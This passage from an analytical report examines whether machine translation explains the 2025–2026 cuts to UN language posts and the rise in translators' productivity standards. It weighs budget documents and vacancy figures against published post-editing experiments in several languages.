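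The draft covers language posts in general and does not explain any particular vacancy. A post can also be empty because the last competitive examination produced too few good candidates, or because someone retired just before the count. But the timing supports the committee, because the UN was already sharply cutting its spending on temporary staff in 2024, before Guterres launched UN80 in March 2025.

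The cuts also damaged the service. In its June 2025 report on conferences, the United Nations described delays in translating treaties and in producing verbatim and summary records. DGACM had concentrated on its core work and had cut back or postponed training and outreach, which it called crucial for keeping the language services going. If a service stops training people in 2024, the effect may not show until it needs experienced revisers some years later.

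Officials were still giving the same explanation in mid-2026. Movses Abelian, the head of DGACM, told member states that the funding environment had forced the department to contain its spending. He said it now gave priority to meetings in the official calendar, kept more strictly to scheduled hours, processed documents faster and relied less on outside capacity. He was speaking at the UN's *Interactive dialogue between Member States and the Secretariat*, which has an automatic transcript. At the same meeting, Catherine Pollard, who heads the UN's management department, listed unfilled vacancies among the measures her own department had taken to conserve cash.

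Officials have an interest in this explanation because it blames governments that do not pay, and Abelian was speaking to government representatives. Even so, it fits the spending figures much better than an explanation based on software does.

### UN80

Managers leave posts vacant because the UN is short of cash, and they could start recruiting if every government paid its arrears. That money would not restore the posts that the Assembly abolished. The immediate cause of those cuts was the UN80 review of spending.

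Guterres presented the review as a search for efficiencies, but he also said that resources were shrinking. According to the revised estimates, the cuts focused on the larger departments, and DGACM is one of the largest. Its budget ended up 17.0% below the April proposal, not counting the money that moved elsewhere with the 23 posts. The Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs lost 15.4%, not counting an exempt fund, and the small Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies lost 15.1%. But the political department lost a larger share of its posts than DGACM did, abolishing 19% of those in its April proposal compared with DGACM's 16%.

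So many similar percentages suggest that the savings target came first and that each department then worked out how to meet it. DGACM barely stands out from departments whose staff advise on peace talks, although a cut caused by a breakthrough in machine translation would probably have set it apart.

Guterres gave four groups of reasons for the DGACM reduction. One was technology, and the other three were about management. DGACM would coordinate planning across its four centres and restructure some units, give some staff more than one role (for example, both translating and interpreting), and match its resources to changing needs. In discussing the last of these, Guterres admitted that abolishing posts would increase the workload of the remaining staff and lead to "a continued backlog and reduced services to Member States". The UN therefore did not expect efficiency to make up for the lost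 posts, at least in 2026.

### Fewer meetings and shorter documents

A service might also need fewer people because it has less work. UN meetings and reports do not seem to have declined in number, at least up to 2024. That year the UN system supported about 27,000 meetings and produced some 1,100 reports, 20% more than in 1990, according to Capital Ethiopia (2025), an Addis Ababa newspaper reporting on a briefing by Guterres. He complained that the volume was pushing everyone to breaking point. In its April plan for 2026, DGACM expected demand to grow.

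The number of words translated fell 8.5%, from 243 million in 2023 to 222 million in 2024. Part of the drop may come from a change in counting, because New York's 2023 total includes editorial corrections and its 2024 total may not. The number of words edited, a rough guide to how much text arrives, fell by only 2.5%. Backlogs of treaties and meeting records were growing, so some of the drop in translation probably happened because there were fewer people to do it, and it would be a mistake to cite that drop as evidence that fewer are needed.

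Documents have become shorter since then, some of them much shorter. Abelian told member states that the reports of the Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with human rights and social questions, used to fill 567 pages. At the session that began in September 2025 they came to 92. At 500 words a page, a generous estimate, this saves translators about 240,000 words in each of five languages, or 1.2 million in all. That is roughly half a percent of what the four centres translated in 2024. Many such reductions would add up, but this one came after Guterres had proposed the post cuts and is far too small to account for them.

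Some of the reduction in meeting services is a way of saving money. When DGACM turns down requests for meetings outside the calendar because it cannot staff them, interpreters do less work even though there is demand for more.

### AI

The official explanation for the DGACM cuts lists technology first, under the heading "Leveraging technology". IISD's *UN Revises 2026 Programme Budget Estimates, Responds to UN80 Initiative* also mentions automation among the general ways to save money. A staff representative who concludes from these papers that the UN is replacing posts with software has some grounds for it.

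The passage on DGACM gives little detail, though. According to the revised estimates, the department will cultivate an agile and creative culture and develop skills in areas such as data analytics, strategic foresight and behavioural science to make use of new technological capabilities. The passage does not mention AI or any translation tool, and it gives no estimate of the hours a tool would save. DGACM had used almost the same sentence in April, in the United Nations proposal that kept every Professional post. Its plans for technology were the same in both documents, but the UN's savings target had changed, so the plans can hardly explain why the UN could afford 126 Professional posts in April but not in September.

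In the June 2025 report on conferences, DGACM was still assessing what AI and language technologies could do, with attention to treating the six languages equally. It did not claim that year that AI had already transformed its work.

The savings do not seem to have come from confidence in machine translation, which should have led to the deepest cuts where the technology is most useful. Across the four centres, spending on temporary translators between 2023 and 2024 fell by 63% for Arabic, 59% for Spanish, 56% for English, 45% for French, 44% for Chinese and 27% for Russian. Arabic had the largest cut, even though it is not the easiest of these languages for a machine to translate. The temporary budget for interpreters also fell by a third, although the UN still uses people to interpret at its official meetings.

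The vacancy figures are less clear-cut. In New York, 23% of translation posts were vacant, compared with 10% of interpretation posts, as one would expect if managers were counting on software to help the translators. A simpler explanation is that managers who are short of staff try to fill interpretation posts first, because a meeting can't proceed without interpreters, whereas a document can wait. In Nairobi the pattern was the reverse, with 32% of interpretation posts and 6% of translation posts vacant, although Nairobi has so few posts that one person changes the rate by several percentage points.

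Geneva offers the best evidence that something was making up for missing people. It translated almost as many words in 2024 as in 2023, with less than half the money for temporary translators and no more for contractors. Output per staff member rose from 2,166 to 2,527 words a day. Better software may have contributed. But the amount of text revised also fell by about a third, from 16.8 million words to 11.3 million, which may have given senior translators more time to translate. Longer hours could also have helped. Without a record of how people spent their time, there is no way to tell how much of the gain came from the software.

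The case that software has replaced some support posts is stronger. With eLUNa, text-processing staff have less layout to rebuild. At the end of 2024, more than a fifth of text-processing posts were vacant in New York, Geneva and Vienna, and New York had abolished two such posts that year. The 2026 cut then fell most heavily on General Service posts. Some of this is probably due to automation, but of an older and simpler kind than the AI in Abdellaoui's article. The General Service figures also include many people who do other work.

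### Cause or justification?

The budget papers for 2026 justify the DGACM cut without calculating how many posts AI had made unnecessary. The most convincing proof that AI caused translators to lose their posts would be such a calculation, made before September 2025, that named the software and subtracted the time spent correcting errors from the time saved in each official language. Minutes of a meeting at which managers decided not to fill a post because of machine translation would also be convincing, but only for that post.

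If technology were an after-the-fact justification, officials would first settle on a sum to save, then choose which posts to cut, and only then cite technology to show that the remaining staff could cope. They would have no measurements from before the decision, and they might describe technology in the same way whether or not they were cutting posts. The 2025 documents look much more like this, although Guterres did not claim that technology would make the cut painless.

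The order of events supports the same conclusion. In December, the Assembly's draft budget resolution raised the workload standards of all language staff by 20%. If everyone delivers 20% more, a service can do the same work with about 17% fewer people, which is close to the 16% of posts that Guterres had proposed to abolish in September. The match may be a coincidence, particularly as many of those posts were not language posts. But if anyone derived one number from the other, they derived the standard from the cut, because the cut was proposed first.

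One official has described this order of events, though not in the language services. At the 2026 dialogue, Ian Phillips, a director in the UN's communications department, said that the liquidity crisis had reduced his colleagues' capacity in some non-official languages and that they were now trying to use technology to help fill the gap. The funding shortage came before the software, so it would be wrong to say that AI had replaced the people who left. But if the software works tolerably well, it becomes harder to justify hiring them back.

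AI could also have influenced where the cuts fell without being the reason for them. A manager who has to save 17% may cut a translator rather than a committee secretary because AI can help the remaining translators. Checking this would require comparing the number of posts each language service lost with the losses in the rest of DGACM. If translation lost far more than its share, and managers had no other good reason for it, Abdellaoui's suspicion would be much better supported.

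Her argument may be more accurate for the next few years than for 2025. If member states pay their dues, DGACM will be able to recruit again, and lack of cash will no longer explain empty posts. Managers will then have to decide how many translators they need, and under the higher standard they will need fewer than before. If they leave posts vacant for that reason and cite machine translation to justify the standard, AI will be part of the cause.

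## How are productivity standards set, and why have they risen?

For decades the UN expected its translators to produce five pages a day. The General Assembly raised this to 5.8 pages at the end of 2020, then by another 20%, to almost seven, at the end of 2025. It cited improvements in technology and working methods for the first increase, but gave no reason for the second in the paragraph ordering it. Before each decision, the UN knew how much its translators produced, but it has not published any measurement of how much of that output was due to software.

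### How the standard works

A standard page has 330 words, so five pages are 1,650 words and 5.8 pages are 1,914. The productivity standard is an average per working day over the year, so a translator who has a slow week on a treaty can make up for it later with easier texts.

Checking a page takes less time than translating one, so DGACM converts different tasks into a common unit. Staff who challenged the standards before the UN Dispute Tribunal, the UN's internal employment court, described the conversion in *Ovcharenko et al. Kutner et al. v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2023). A translated page that a colleague will revise counts as one page. A page of self-revision, which the translator both translates and clears for issue, counts as 0.91. A page of someone else's translation counts as 0.42 for the reviser. Someone who revises 6.9 pages and self-revises 3.2 in a day is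 therefore credited with 5.8 pages.

The next table shows the daily standard for each task and, in brackets, the minutes per page in an eight-hour day. The revision figures follow from the 0.42 weight, and the last column assumes that the 20% applies equally to all three tasks.

| | At 5 pages | At 5.8 pages | With a further 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 5.0 (96 min) | 5.8 (83 min) | 7.0 (69 min) |
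| Self-revision | 5.5 (87 min) | 6.4 (75 min) | 7.7 (63 min) |
| Revision | 11.9 (40 min) | 13.8 (35 min) | 16.6 (29 min) |

The 69 minutes also have to cover looking up terms, reading the resolutions a document cites and answering email. If such tasks take an hour a day, 60 minutes remain.

Self-revisers have to produce more pages than other translators, even though nobody else checks their work. They are usually more experienced, and so presumably faster, but the staff who went to the Tribunal argued that self-revision is more exacting and needs more time.

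Post-editing has no separate weight in the conversion the staff described, so a page counts the same whether the translator tidied up a good machine draft or discarded a bad one and started again.

DGACM planned to discount recycled text, which UN staff call reprise, from January 2023, so that sentences repeated from earlier documents would add less to a translator's total. This discount would already account for the time that translation memory saves, so raising the standard because translators have translation memory would count the same saving twice.

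### From five pages to seven

UN officials studied translators' output long before they had machine translation. A report by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit (1980) tabulated translators' and revisers' output per working day in 1978. IAMLADP (1997), a network of language-service managers from across the UN system, later sent its member organisations a questionnaire on their workload standards.

Governments have expected for more than 25 years that computers would help language staff produce more. In 1998 the General Assembly was concerned that new technologies should not harm the quality of translation, and in its next session it expected them to "enhance further the productivity of conference services". A technology report by the United Nations (2000) quotes both passages.

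The UN General Assembly first acted on the issue in its resolution of 31 December 2020, *Questions relating to the proposed programme budget for 2021* (2021). It welcomed the higher output of the translation services, attributed it to "new working methods and technologies", and concluded that the increase justified replacing a standard from the "pre-computer era". Abdellaoui writes that standards have risen partly because of gains expected from technology, but the 2020 resolution cited technology to explain gains that translators had already made.

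The Assembly was also saving money. In the same resolution, it noted "with serious concern" that measures to save cash had left some language services much shorter of staff than others. It cut $250,000 from software and licences and $300,000 from training. These sums are small relative to the whole UN budget, but the cuts are hard to reconcile with a decision to expect more of staff because they have better tools.

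DGACM applied the new standard to individual translators from 1 May 2021. In a survey reported in Global Issues' *How Technology Can Promote Multilingualism & How it Cannot* (2021), 80% of translators said they could not reach the new target while meeting minimum quality standards. They were making a prediction and had an interest in a lower target, so the survey is better evidence of how little they trusted the software than of what it could do.

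In December 2022 the Assembly told the Secretary-General to apply the individual standards in full, with matching increases for revision and self-revision. The 20% increase followed in December 2025, eight months after a United Nations budget proposal mentioned possible efficiency gains from AI. The Assembly adopted the increase without a vote, according to the United Nations' *Administrative and Budgetary Committee (Fifth Committee)*.

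The United Nations issued the draft resolution two days before the Assembly adopted it. The draft's paragraph on workload refers to three paragraphs of an ACABQ report and asks the Secretary-General to report back in future budget proposals, but it does not mention technology. The 20% increase covers "all language staff", which presumably includes interpreters. Their normal workload of seven meetings a week would rise to 8.4. Software cannot shorten the time an interpreter spends on a delegate's speech, so time saved by machine translation cannot justify an increase for interpreters. Using one round number for such different jobs looks more like a budget decision than the result of measuring any particular tool.

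### Who decides, and did anyone ask the staff?

Governments set the headline productivity figure through negotiations in the Fifth Committee, the General Assembly's budget committee, with advice from the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ). The Fifth Committee's chair submitted the 2025 text after informal consultations, so the document does not show which government wanted 20% or whether the Secretariat suggested it.

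The head of DGACM then decides how the number applies to each person, and this step led to the court case. The Assembly had called the old standards "notional". The staff argued that the Assembly was changing a planning figure, used to work out how many people a service needs, and that DGACM had turned it into a personal target. According to the staff, the figure appears in performance appraisals with the phrase "a floor, not a ceiling", and the UN can and does dismiss people who fall short of it.

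Suppose one translator averages 1,600 words a day and another 2,400. Their combined average of 2,000 is enough for a plan based on 1,914 words each. But if 1,914 is a personal minimum, the first translator fails to meet it, even if assigned the hardest documents.

DGACM set up a working group in January 2021 to put the Assembly's decision into practice. The group studied UN workload papers dating back to 1947. For self-revision, which the Assembly had not mentioned, it proposed a proportionate increase from 5.5 to 6.4 pages. Staff objected that DGACM had no empirical study behind this figure, and the reasoning the Tribunal describes is indeed mostly arithmetic.

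Managers held five information sessions for staff in January and February 2021, two meetings with staff representatives and a town hall meeting on 8 April, all after the Assembly had set the standard at 5.8 pages. The staff also complained that the working group consisted only of managers, and that DGACM's head had said consultation was unnecessary because the initiative came from the Assembly. If that is right, the staff had no say in the number, because governments chose it without them and the department then treated it as settled.

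The Tribunal rejected the case in January 2023. It found that DGACM's head had the authority to set the self-revision standard and had consulted staff adequately, since consultation does not require agreement. Its task was to decide whether the decision was lawful and reasonable, not whether it was the best one. The judgment therefore does not establish that people can translate and check 6.4 pages every day without working longer hours or making more mistakes.

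### Did the UN measure the gains first?

DGACM has long tracked translators' output. In the United Nations' *Draft report* (2017) on a meeting of the Committee on Conferences, a Secretariat representative explained that the output figure is the average number of words each translator processes per day. The last figures the United Nations published before the 20% increase, in words per staff member per workday, were as follows.

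| | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | Change, 2020 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2,182 | 2,125 | 2,253 | +3% |
| Geneva | 1,914 | 2,166 | 2,527 | +32% |
| Vienna | 2,211 | 2,108 | 2,702 | +22% |
| Nairobi | 1,814 | 2,215 | 2,339 | +29% |

The Assembly largely raised the standard to match what translators already did. In 2020 Geneva averaged exactly 5.8 pages a day, and only Nairobi averaged less. The standard after the 20% increase is about 2,297 words a day. By 2024 three of the four centres had passed it, and New York was 2% short. The self-revision standard is higher, now about 2,534 words a day, and only Vienna averaged more than that in 2024.

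These comparisons are rough. New York's 2024 figure leaves out the English translation service. The published averages do not distinguish self-revision from ordinary translation, and they may include recycled text that DGACM discounts when it assesses individuals.

More importantly, the figures measure output per day, not per hour. A translator who works ten hours instead of eight at the same speed produces 25% more a day, which would appear in the table as higher productivity. The staff told the Tribunal that 74% of respondents to their 2021 survey, and 71% in 2022, reported working longer hours or weekends. People unhappy about a target may be more likely to respond. But if even half of the respondents worked an extra hour a day, some of the apparent gain came from unpaid time, and a higher standard makes that time compulsory.

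Translators also spent less time checking one another's work. Across the four centres, revision fell from 59.4 million words in 2019 to 24.5 million in 2024, or by 59%, while translation fell by only 9%. DGACM counts revising a word as 0.42 of translating one, so revising 34.9 million fewer words frees enough time to translate 14.7 million. This is about 7% of what the centres translated in 2024, so it explains only a small part of the rise in Geneva, Vienna and Nairobi.

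Better software probably explains some of the rest, but it cannot easily explain why output rose by 32% in Geneva and 3% in New York, since both use eLUNa. Differences in documents, staffing and counting methods must matter too. The published productivity figures are broken down by conference centre, not by language, so they don't settle Abdellaoui's question of whether anyone has measured the gains in all six official languages.

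Readers did not seem to notice any harm to quality. In DGACM's 2024 survey, 105 of the 116 people who rated translated documents in New York called them good or very good, as did 122 of 133 in Geneva. These ratings are only mildly reassuring, because most delegates read only one version of a document and would rarely spot a fluent sentence that means something different from the original.

To isolate the software's effect, DGACM would have to measure how long it takes to translate similar texts with and without machine drafts in each language, including the time spent finding errors. Neither the Assembly's resolutions nor the Tribunal's account of the working group mentions such a test.

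### What a higher standard does to staffing

Managers can estimate how many translators a service needs with a simple formula:

N = W / (s × d)

N is the number of translators, W is the number of words to translate in a year, s is the daily standard in words, and d is the number of days each translator spends translating. A hypothetical service has 10 million words to translate a year and 210 working days per translator.

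| Daily standard | Words a day | Translators needed | Minutes per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 1,650 | 28.9 | 96 |
| 5.8 pages | 1,914 | 24.9 | 83 |
| 6.96 pages | 2,297 | 20.7 | 69 |

Together, the two increases cut the number of translators needed for the same amount of work by 28%, or about eight people. Translators have 27 fewer minutes for each page. If machine drafts save that much time, the service loses nothing. If they save ten minutes, translators have to make up the other 17 minutes by working longer or checking less.

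The formula also shows what happens when a standard is too optimistic. If the service keeps 20.7 translators but they average 6.5 pages instead of 6.96, they fall about 660,000 words short each year. The service then has to pay contractors, rely on overtime or let a backlog build up, and its managers could misread the shortfall as poor performance.

Staffing needs depend as much on the number of days available for translation as on the number of pages. If each translator spends ten days a year on training, d falls from 210 to 200 and the service needs one more person. A manager with a fixed number of staff can therefore meet the standard more easily by cancelling the training.

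### How the UN compares with an EU agency

The Translation Centre for the Bodies of the European Union generally expects its freelance contractors to translate up to 10 pages a day, according to Slator's *Post-Editing Machine Translation according to the European Union*. For machine drafts, it expects up to 15 pages a day for full post-editing and up to 20 for light post-editing, which does not correct style. In an eight-hour day, those maximums equal 48, 32 and 24 minutes a page.

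The Centre's pages are shorter, at 1,500 characters without spaces, or about 283 English words if a word averages 5.3 characters. Ten of its pages equal roughly 8.6 UN pages, 15 equal 12.9 and 20 equal 17.2, all well above the UN's new standard of almost seven.

But the Centre's numbers are upper limits for a day's work, while the UN's is a minimum average for the year. The same tender has a more comparable figure, that a full-time linguist should be able to translate 500 pages, or post-edit 800, in six months. Over 105 working days, this comes to about 1,350 words a day for translation and 2,150 for post-editing. The UN's 2,297 words are 70% above the first figure and slightly above the second. The six-month figures may be deliberately modest, since the Centre also requires bidders to have experience of at least 500 pages.

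The Centre estimates that full post-editing lets a translator handle 50% to 60% more pages than translating from scratch. The UN's standard has risen by 39% since 2020. That increase would be moderate if every page came with a usable machine draft, but part of it is based on older tools, and translators also have to meet the standard on pages where the draft is no help.

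## Do machine drafts save as much time as higher standards assume?

Professional translators work faster with machine drafts in nearly every published experiment. The average effect ranges from a small loss of time to a saving of more than half the drafting time, depending on the language, the software and how realistic the test was. To meet the General Assembly's latest 20% increase in standards without working longer or checking less, a UN translator has to save a sixth of the time per page, on top of whatever older drafts already saved. Some translators probably can, but the published measurements don't show that translators in all six languages can.

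### What the experiments measured

The test closest to UN conditions took place at the European Commission in late 2018. For a month, 20 experienced staff translators did their usual assignments to their usual deadlines, but turned machine translation on for one half of each document and off for the other. The drafts saved 12% of the time spent on new sentences in French and 14% in Finnish. The French translators had an older statistical system and the Finnish ones a neural system, so current software would probably do better. Individual results varied a lot. Two of the five French translators with enough data to compare were slower with the drafts. One of them was 36% slower but thought the drafts made no difference.

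Commercial records show larger gains. The translation researcher Silvia Terribile analysed 90 million words that 879 translators produced for one agency over two and a half years. Post-editing was 66% faster than translating from scratch on average, ranging from 130% faster for English to French to 7% slower for English to Swedish. The agency tended to send well-structured, repetitive texts for post-editing, so some of the gain may come from easier material. For English to Polish, a few extremely fast jobs made post-editing 18% faster overall, although it was 4% slower in 89% of the jobs.

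Random assignment avoids the problem of easier texts. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) assigned 300 freelance translators to work alone or with one of 13 large language models. They translated short business, academic and literary texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. A task took ten minutes on average without AI and just under seven with it, a saving of 31%. Professional graders gave the AI-assisted translations slightly higher marks, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

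*DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022) compared six target languages under the same conditions. Eighteen professionals, three for each language, translated short English extracts from scratch or corrected a draft from Google Translate or mBART-50, an open translation model. Correcting a draft was faster in every language with both systems, but the study did not assess the quality of the finished translations.

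Some of these results are given as time saved and others as increases in speed. The same gain looks bigger as an increase in speed, since a translator who saves 31% of the time works 45% faster. The table gives every result in both measures.

| Test | Languages | Drafting time saved | Gain in drafting speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2018 | French, Finnish | 12%, 14% | 14%, 16% |
| Terribile | 11 language pairs | 40% | 66% |
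| Merali | Spanish, Hindi, Arabic | 31% | 45% |
| Sarti and colleagues, Google drafts | Six languages | 24% to 54% | 32% to 119% |
| Sarti and colleagues, mBART-50 drafts | Six languages | 9% to 49% | 10% to 95% |

The Commission's savings are smaller than most of the others, but they may deserve extra weight because its translators were highly qualified staff working on real institutional documents, with a translation memory and many earlier texts to consult. But its software is now eight years old, and the researchers could extract reliable times for only about 34,000 words.

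Working faster does not seem to have lowered quality, at least in Spanish. In Killman and Rodríguez-Castro's *Post-editing vs. translating in the legal context*, 26 translators worked on legal texts from English, and post-editing was faster and produced better translations. In *Machine translation for language access in government settings*, 27 professionals translated, post-edited or graded official documents for the public. Post-editing was significantly faster and the quality was similar, and GPT-4 produced better drafts than DeepL or Google Translate. *Extending CREAMT* (2025) found that even literary translators, whose work should be among the hardest to speed up, took significantly less time with drafts from large language models and were about as creative.

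*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a program that grades translations. The program ranked post-edited human translations first or second in every language pair that included them, while translations that people wrote from scratch came 13th on average. Human judges had not yet confirmed the ranking, and the program may score text higher simply because it has been revised more.

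These findings count in favour of higher standards. But while a government form in Spanish has one author who wants to be understood, a UN resolution may have dozens, some of whom want a phrase to stay vague. A translator needs time to recognise deliberate vagueness, with or without a machine draft.

### From drafting time to a day's output

Translators also spend time reading the source, looking up earlier documents, querying the editor and checking the finished text. A machine draft speeds up only part of this work, and it can add to the checking. A simple formula gives the effect on the time for a whole page:

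T = 1 − (d × g) + c

T is the new total time as a share of the old, d is the share of the old time spent on drafting, g is the share of drafting time that the machine saves, and c is the extra checking time as a share of the old total. Output is proportional to 1/T.

As an illustration, suppose that drafting takes 60% of a translator's time and AI cuts drafting time by 30%. Total time falls by 18%, so the translator can produce about 22% more. But if checking the machine's work adds back 10% of the original total time, total time falls by only 8% and output rises by about 9%, well short of a 20% increase.

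The same formula gives the saving in drafting time that a translator needs in order to produce 20% more in the same hours.

| Drafting's share of total time | No extra checking | Checking adds 5% | Checking adds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 54% | 67% |
| 60% | 28% | 36% | 44% |
| 80% | 21% | 27% | 33% |

Merali's 31% would be enough in three of the nine cases, and Terribile's 40% in five. The Commission's 14% would not be enough in any of them.

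The Commission's data also give a rough idea of how much of a translator's time drafting takes. Without machine help, its French translators translated new sentences at between 450 and 720 words an hour, or 28 to 44 minutes for a UN page of 330 words. The UN's standard before the latest increase allowed 83 minutes a page. If UN translators work at a similar speed, drafting takes between a third and a half of that time, less than the 60% in the example. The comparison is loose because the documents differ and the Commission's timings include some thinking and looking up as well as typing. One Commission translator remarked that typing was a very small part of the job.

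Better models can't reduce drafting time to zero, because someone still has to read each sentence against the original. When the Commission's Finnish translators accepted a machine sentence without changing a word, they still spent 34% as long on it as translating from scratch would have taken. Those sentences averaged only 11 words, and accepting long, complicated ones might save proportionally less time. With drafting at 60% of total time, perfect drafts would therefore save at most about 40% of the total and raise output by two thirds. The 20% increase the UN is asking for therefore isn't impossible in principle.

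*QE4PE* (2025) reports a test of whether software that highlights likely mistakes in a machine draft makes checking quicker. Some of the 42 professional post-editors in the test saw the highlights, which did not reliably save time. On biomedical texts, two thirds of the translators who used them were slower than when they worked without them, some taking up to twice as long.

The EU's Translation Centre plans on a large saving even with checking included. Its six-month figures, 500 pages translated or 800 post-edited, imply 37.5% less time per page. According to Slator, its contractors must verify every segment and deliver text that needs no further revision. However, the saving is an assumption in a call for tenders, not a measurement, and the contractors bear the cost if a page takes longer than planned.

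### Text that was already translated

Most experiments compare machine drafts with translating from scratch, but UN translators start with a translation memory that fills in much of a routine report. Machine drafts can't save time on sentences the memory has already supplied.

Suppose that half of an 8,000-word report repeats earlier documents. A translator handles 500 new words an hour, or 2,500 words an hour when translation memory supplies the translation and the translator only has to check it. Machine drafts save 30% of the time on the new half.

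| Method | New text | Repeated text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from scratch | 8.0 hours | 8.0 hours | 16.0 hours |
| With translation memory | 8.0 hours | 1.6 hours | 9.6 hours |
| With memory and machine drafts | 5.6 hours | 1.6 hours | 7.2 hours |

Together, the tools save 8.8 hours, or 55% of the original time, but machine translation accounts for only 2.4 of those hours. For a service that has had a translation memory for years, the relevant figure is the 25% that machine translation saves compared with using the memory alone.

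In the Commission's documents, new sentences made up only 42% of the words in the French sample and 47% in the Finnish one. The rest came from the translation memory or needed no translation. If machine drafts save 14% of the time spent on new sentences, they save a smaller share of the time spent on a whole document. The saving doesn't fall by half, though, because new words take longer to translate than repeated ones.

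Machine translation can still be well worth adding to a translation memory. *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (Läubli, Amrhein and colleagues, 2019) tested this at a Swiss bank, where translators worked with their existing memory and terminology, either alone or with neural drafts added. The drafts saved substantial time, and the translations were as good or slightly better.

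If the UN discounts recycled text when it counts words towards the standard, as DGACM planned to do from 2023, most of the words counted will be new. The 30% saving on new text would then be a better guide to what translators can deliver than the 25% saving on the whole report.

### The drafts that translators already had

The UN has had its own machine translation system for more than a decade, so its translators already had machine drafts to work from when the Assembly raised the standard in December 2025. For software alone to justify the extra 20%, newer drafts have to save that much compared with the older ones, which is harder than saving it compared with translating without a draft.

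In Merali's experiment, which compared better models with worse ones, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the time for a task by a further 12.3%. If drafting takes 60% of the total time and machine drafts need no extra checking, raising output by 20% requires cutting drafting time by 28%. On a straight-line projection, that would take a little over two tenfold increases in training compute.

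Merali also split the participants into a faster and a slower half, based on how long they took on a first task without AI. Each tenfold increase in training compute saved the slower half 21.1% of their time, but the faster half only 4.9%. UN translators have to pass a competitive examination and most work to a daily target, so they are likely to resemble the faster half. At 4.9%, the same projection requires almost six tenfold increases. That figure is at best a rough guide, because developers now improve models in many ways besides training them with more computing power. But it suggests that the average gain among freelancers overstates the time better models will save UN staff.

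Improvements in the software around a model can be just as valuable. In *CHORUS*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 30 licensed English–Chinese translators a tool with separate AI assistants for accuracy, terminology, style and other aspects of a translation. The tool also tracked each translator's earlier corrections. The translators finished 33.8% sooner than when they used GPT-5.3 through an ordinary chat window, and their translations scored higher on automatic measures. Six professionals the researchers interviewed beforehand all relied mainly on general chatbots for AI help. One complained that a chatbot rewrites everything at once, so the translator has to recheck it.

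The study has no timings for translation without AI, so it doesn't show how much time the tool saves overall. It shows that two translators with the same kind of AI can have very different working days. eLUNa, the UN's translation application, already puts drafts, terms and past translations in one window, which should give UN staff some of this advantage. Staff who paste sentences into a chatbot on a private subscription get much less of it.

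The UN may not need software to deliver the full 20%, because three of its four conference centres already averaged more than the new standard in 2024. Unpaid overtime may have contributed to those averages, however, and a translator who was below them needs a larger increase in output to meet the standard.

### Are the drafts equally good in every official language?

Abdellaoui argues that AI performs better in some official languages than in others. An early evaluation of the UN's own system strongly supports her. In *Large-scale multiple language translation accelerator at the United Nations*, Pouliquen, Elizalde and colleagues (2013) asked UN translators to rate the same sentences in five languages. A score of 5 meant that all of the meaning had come through or, for language quality, that the text was flawless. The table also gives each system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with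 a human translation, and the number of words that staff submitted to it.

| From English into | Meaning | Fluency | BLEU | Words submitted per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.30 | 3.20 | 44.1 | 55,659 |
| Chinese | 2.00 | 1.44 | 43.2 | 11,271 |
| French | 3.34 | 2.95 | 51.2 | 2,024 |
| Russian | 3.84 | 3.35 | 50.9 | 7,459 |
| Spanish | 4.01 | 3.52 | 61.8 | 13,347 |

Chinese received far lower ratings than the other languages, although its BLEU score was close to Arabic's. The researchers suspected that the evaluators' attitudes had affected the ratings. The Spanish evaluators, who gave the highest marks, had worked with the system from the start and used it every day. French had a much better BLEU score than Arabic, but the French translators hardly used their system, while the Arabic translators used theirs the most.

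Pouliquen and colleagues also noticed a problem specific to Arabic and Russian. Words in these languages change form according to their role in the sentence, so a draft can have the right meaning and still need many small corrections. Each correction was quick, but together they significantly lengthened post-editing.

The system in that evaluation was statistical, and the ranking of languages has probably changed since. When researchers compared neural and statistical systems on UN documents in 2016, Chinese gained the most from the neural system. The terminology page from WMT (2025), an annual machine translation conference and contest, describes machine translation as nearly as good as human translation for general texts in languages with plenty of training data, which all six official languages have. It describes specialised fields such as law, where terms must be correct and consistent,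 as "far from being solved". Models have improved since, and the UN's terminology database should help with this weakness.

Arabic is the best test of Abdellaoui's claim, and the results depend heavily on the software. In the six-language experiment, mBART-50 drafts made Arabic translators only 10% faster and Italian translators 95% faster. With Google's drafts, the gains were 84% and 96%. By 2021, when the researchers collected the drafts, a good system could therefore help Arabic translators almost as much as Italian ones. But three translators per language are too few to separate differences between languages from differences between translators.

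The Arabic translators in Merali's study took about 58 seconds longer per task than the Spanish ones, roughly 14% of the average time with AI, a borderline statistically significant difference. They may also have been slower without AI, so this does not show that AI helped them less. The Hindi translators were, if anything, slightly quicker than the Spanish ones, although Hindi has less training data.

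The evidence for Russian covers corrections, not time. *LangMark* (2025) presents a large collection of machine translations corrected by linguists, and reports that Russian and Japanese needed more edits than the other languages. This fits the UN's experience in 2013. But neither the Commission's test nor Terribile's data showed a strong link between the number of edits and how long the work takes, probably because a translator can spend five minutes deciding to leave a sentence alone.

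French translators now seem to have good drafts to work from. English to French had the largest speed gain of the 11 language pairs in Terribile's data, although some of that may reflect easier texts. The Cameroonian diplomat Nkalwo Ngoula told UN Geneva (2025) that AI-generated French often feels sanitised and that Molière would turn in his grave. His complaint is about style, which matters less in documents such as UN budget reports.

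For Spanish, both legal experiments found that post-editing was faster with no loss of quality. For Chinese, the 2026 test shows that translation can take a third less time with a better tool than with a chatbot, but it does not show how Chinese compares with French or Arabic.

A current ranking of the five languages would require a test that treats them alike, which ordinary quality scores do not. Sarti and colleagues point out that automatic scores are hardly comparable between target languages, because a system has more ways to miss the expected word in a language with many word forms. The scores are useful mainly for comparing systems in the same language. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that even there, automatic ranking may favour systems that produce several translations and select one by a similar measure.

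The WMT contest is not designed around the UN's needs either. In 2025 it included translation from English into Chinese and Russian, but not into French or Spanish. Its Arabic was Egyptian, a spoken variety quite different from the formal Arabic of UN documents. A system's rank in the contest is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the drafts an Arabic reviser in Geneva receives.

### Can one standard cover all six languages?

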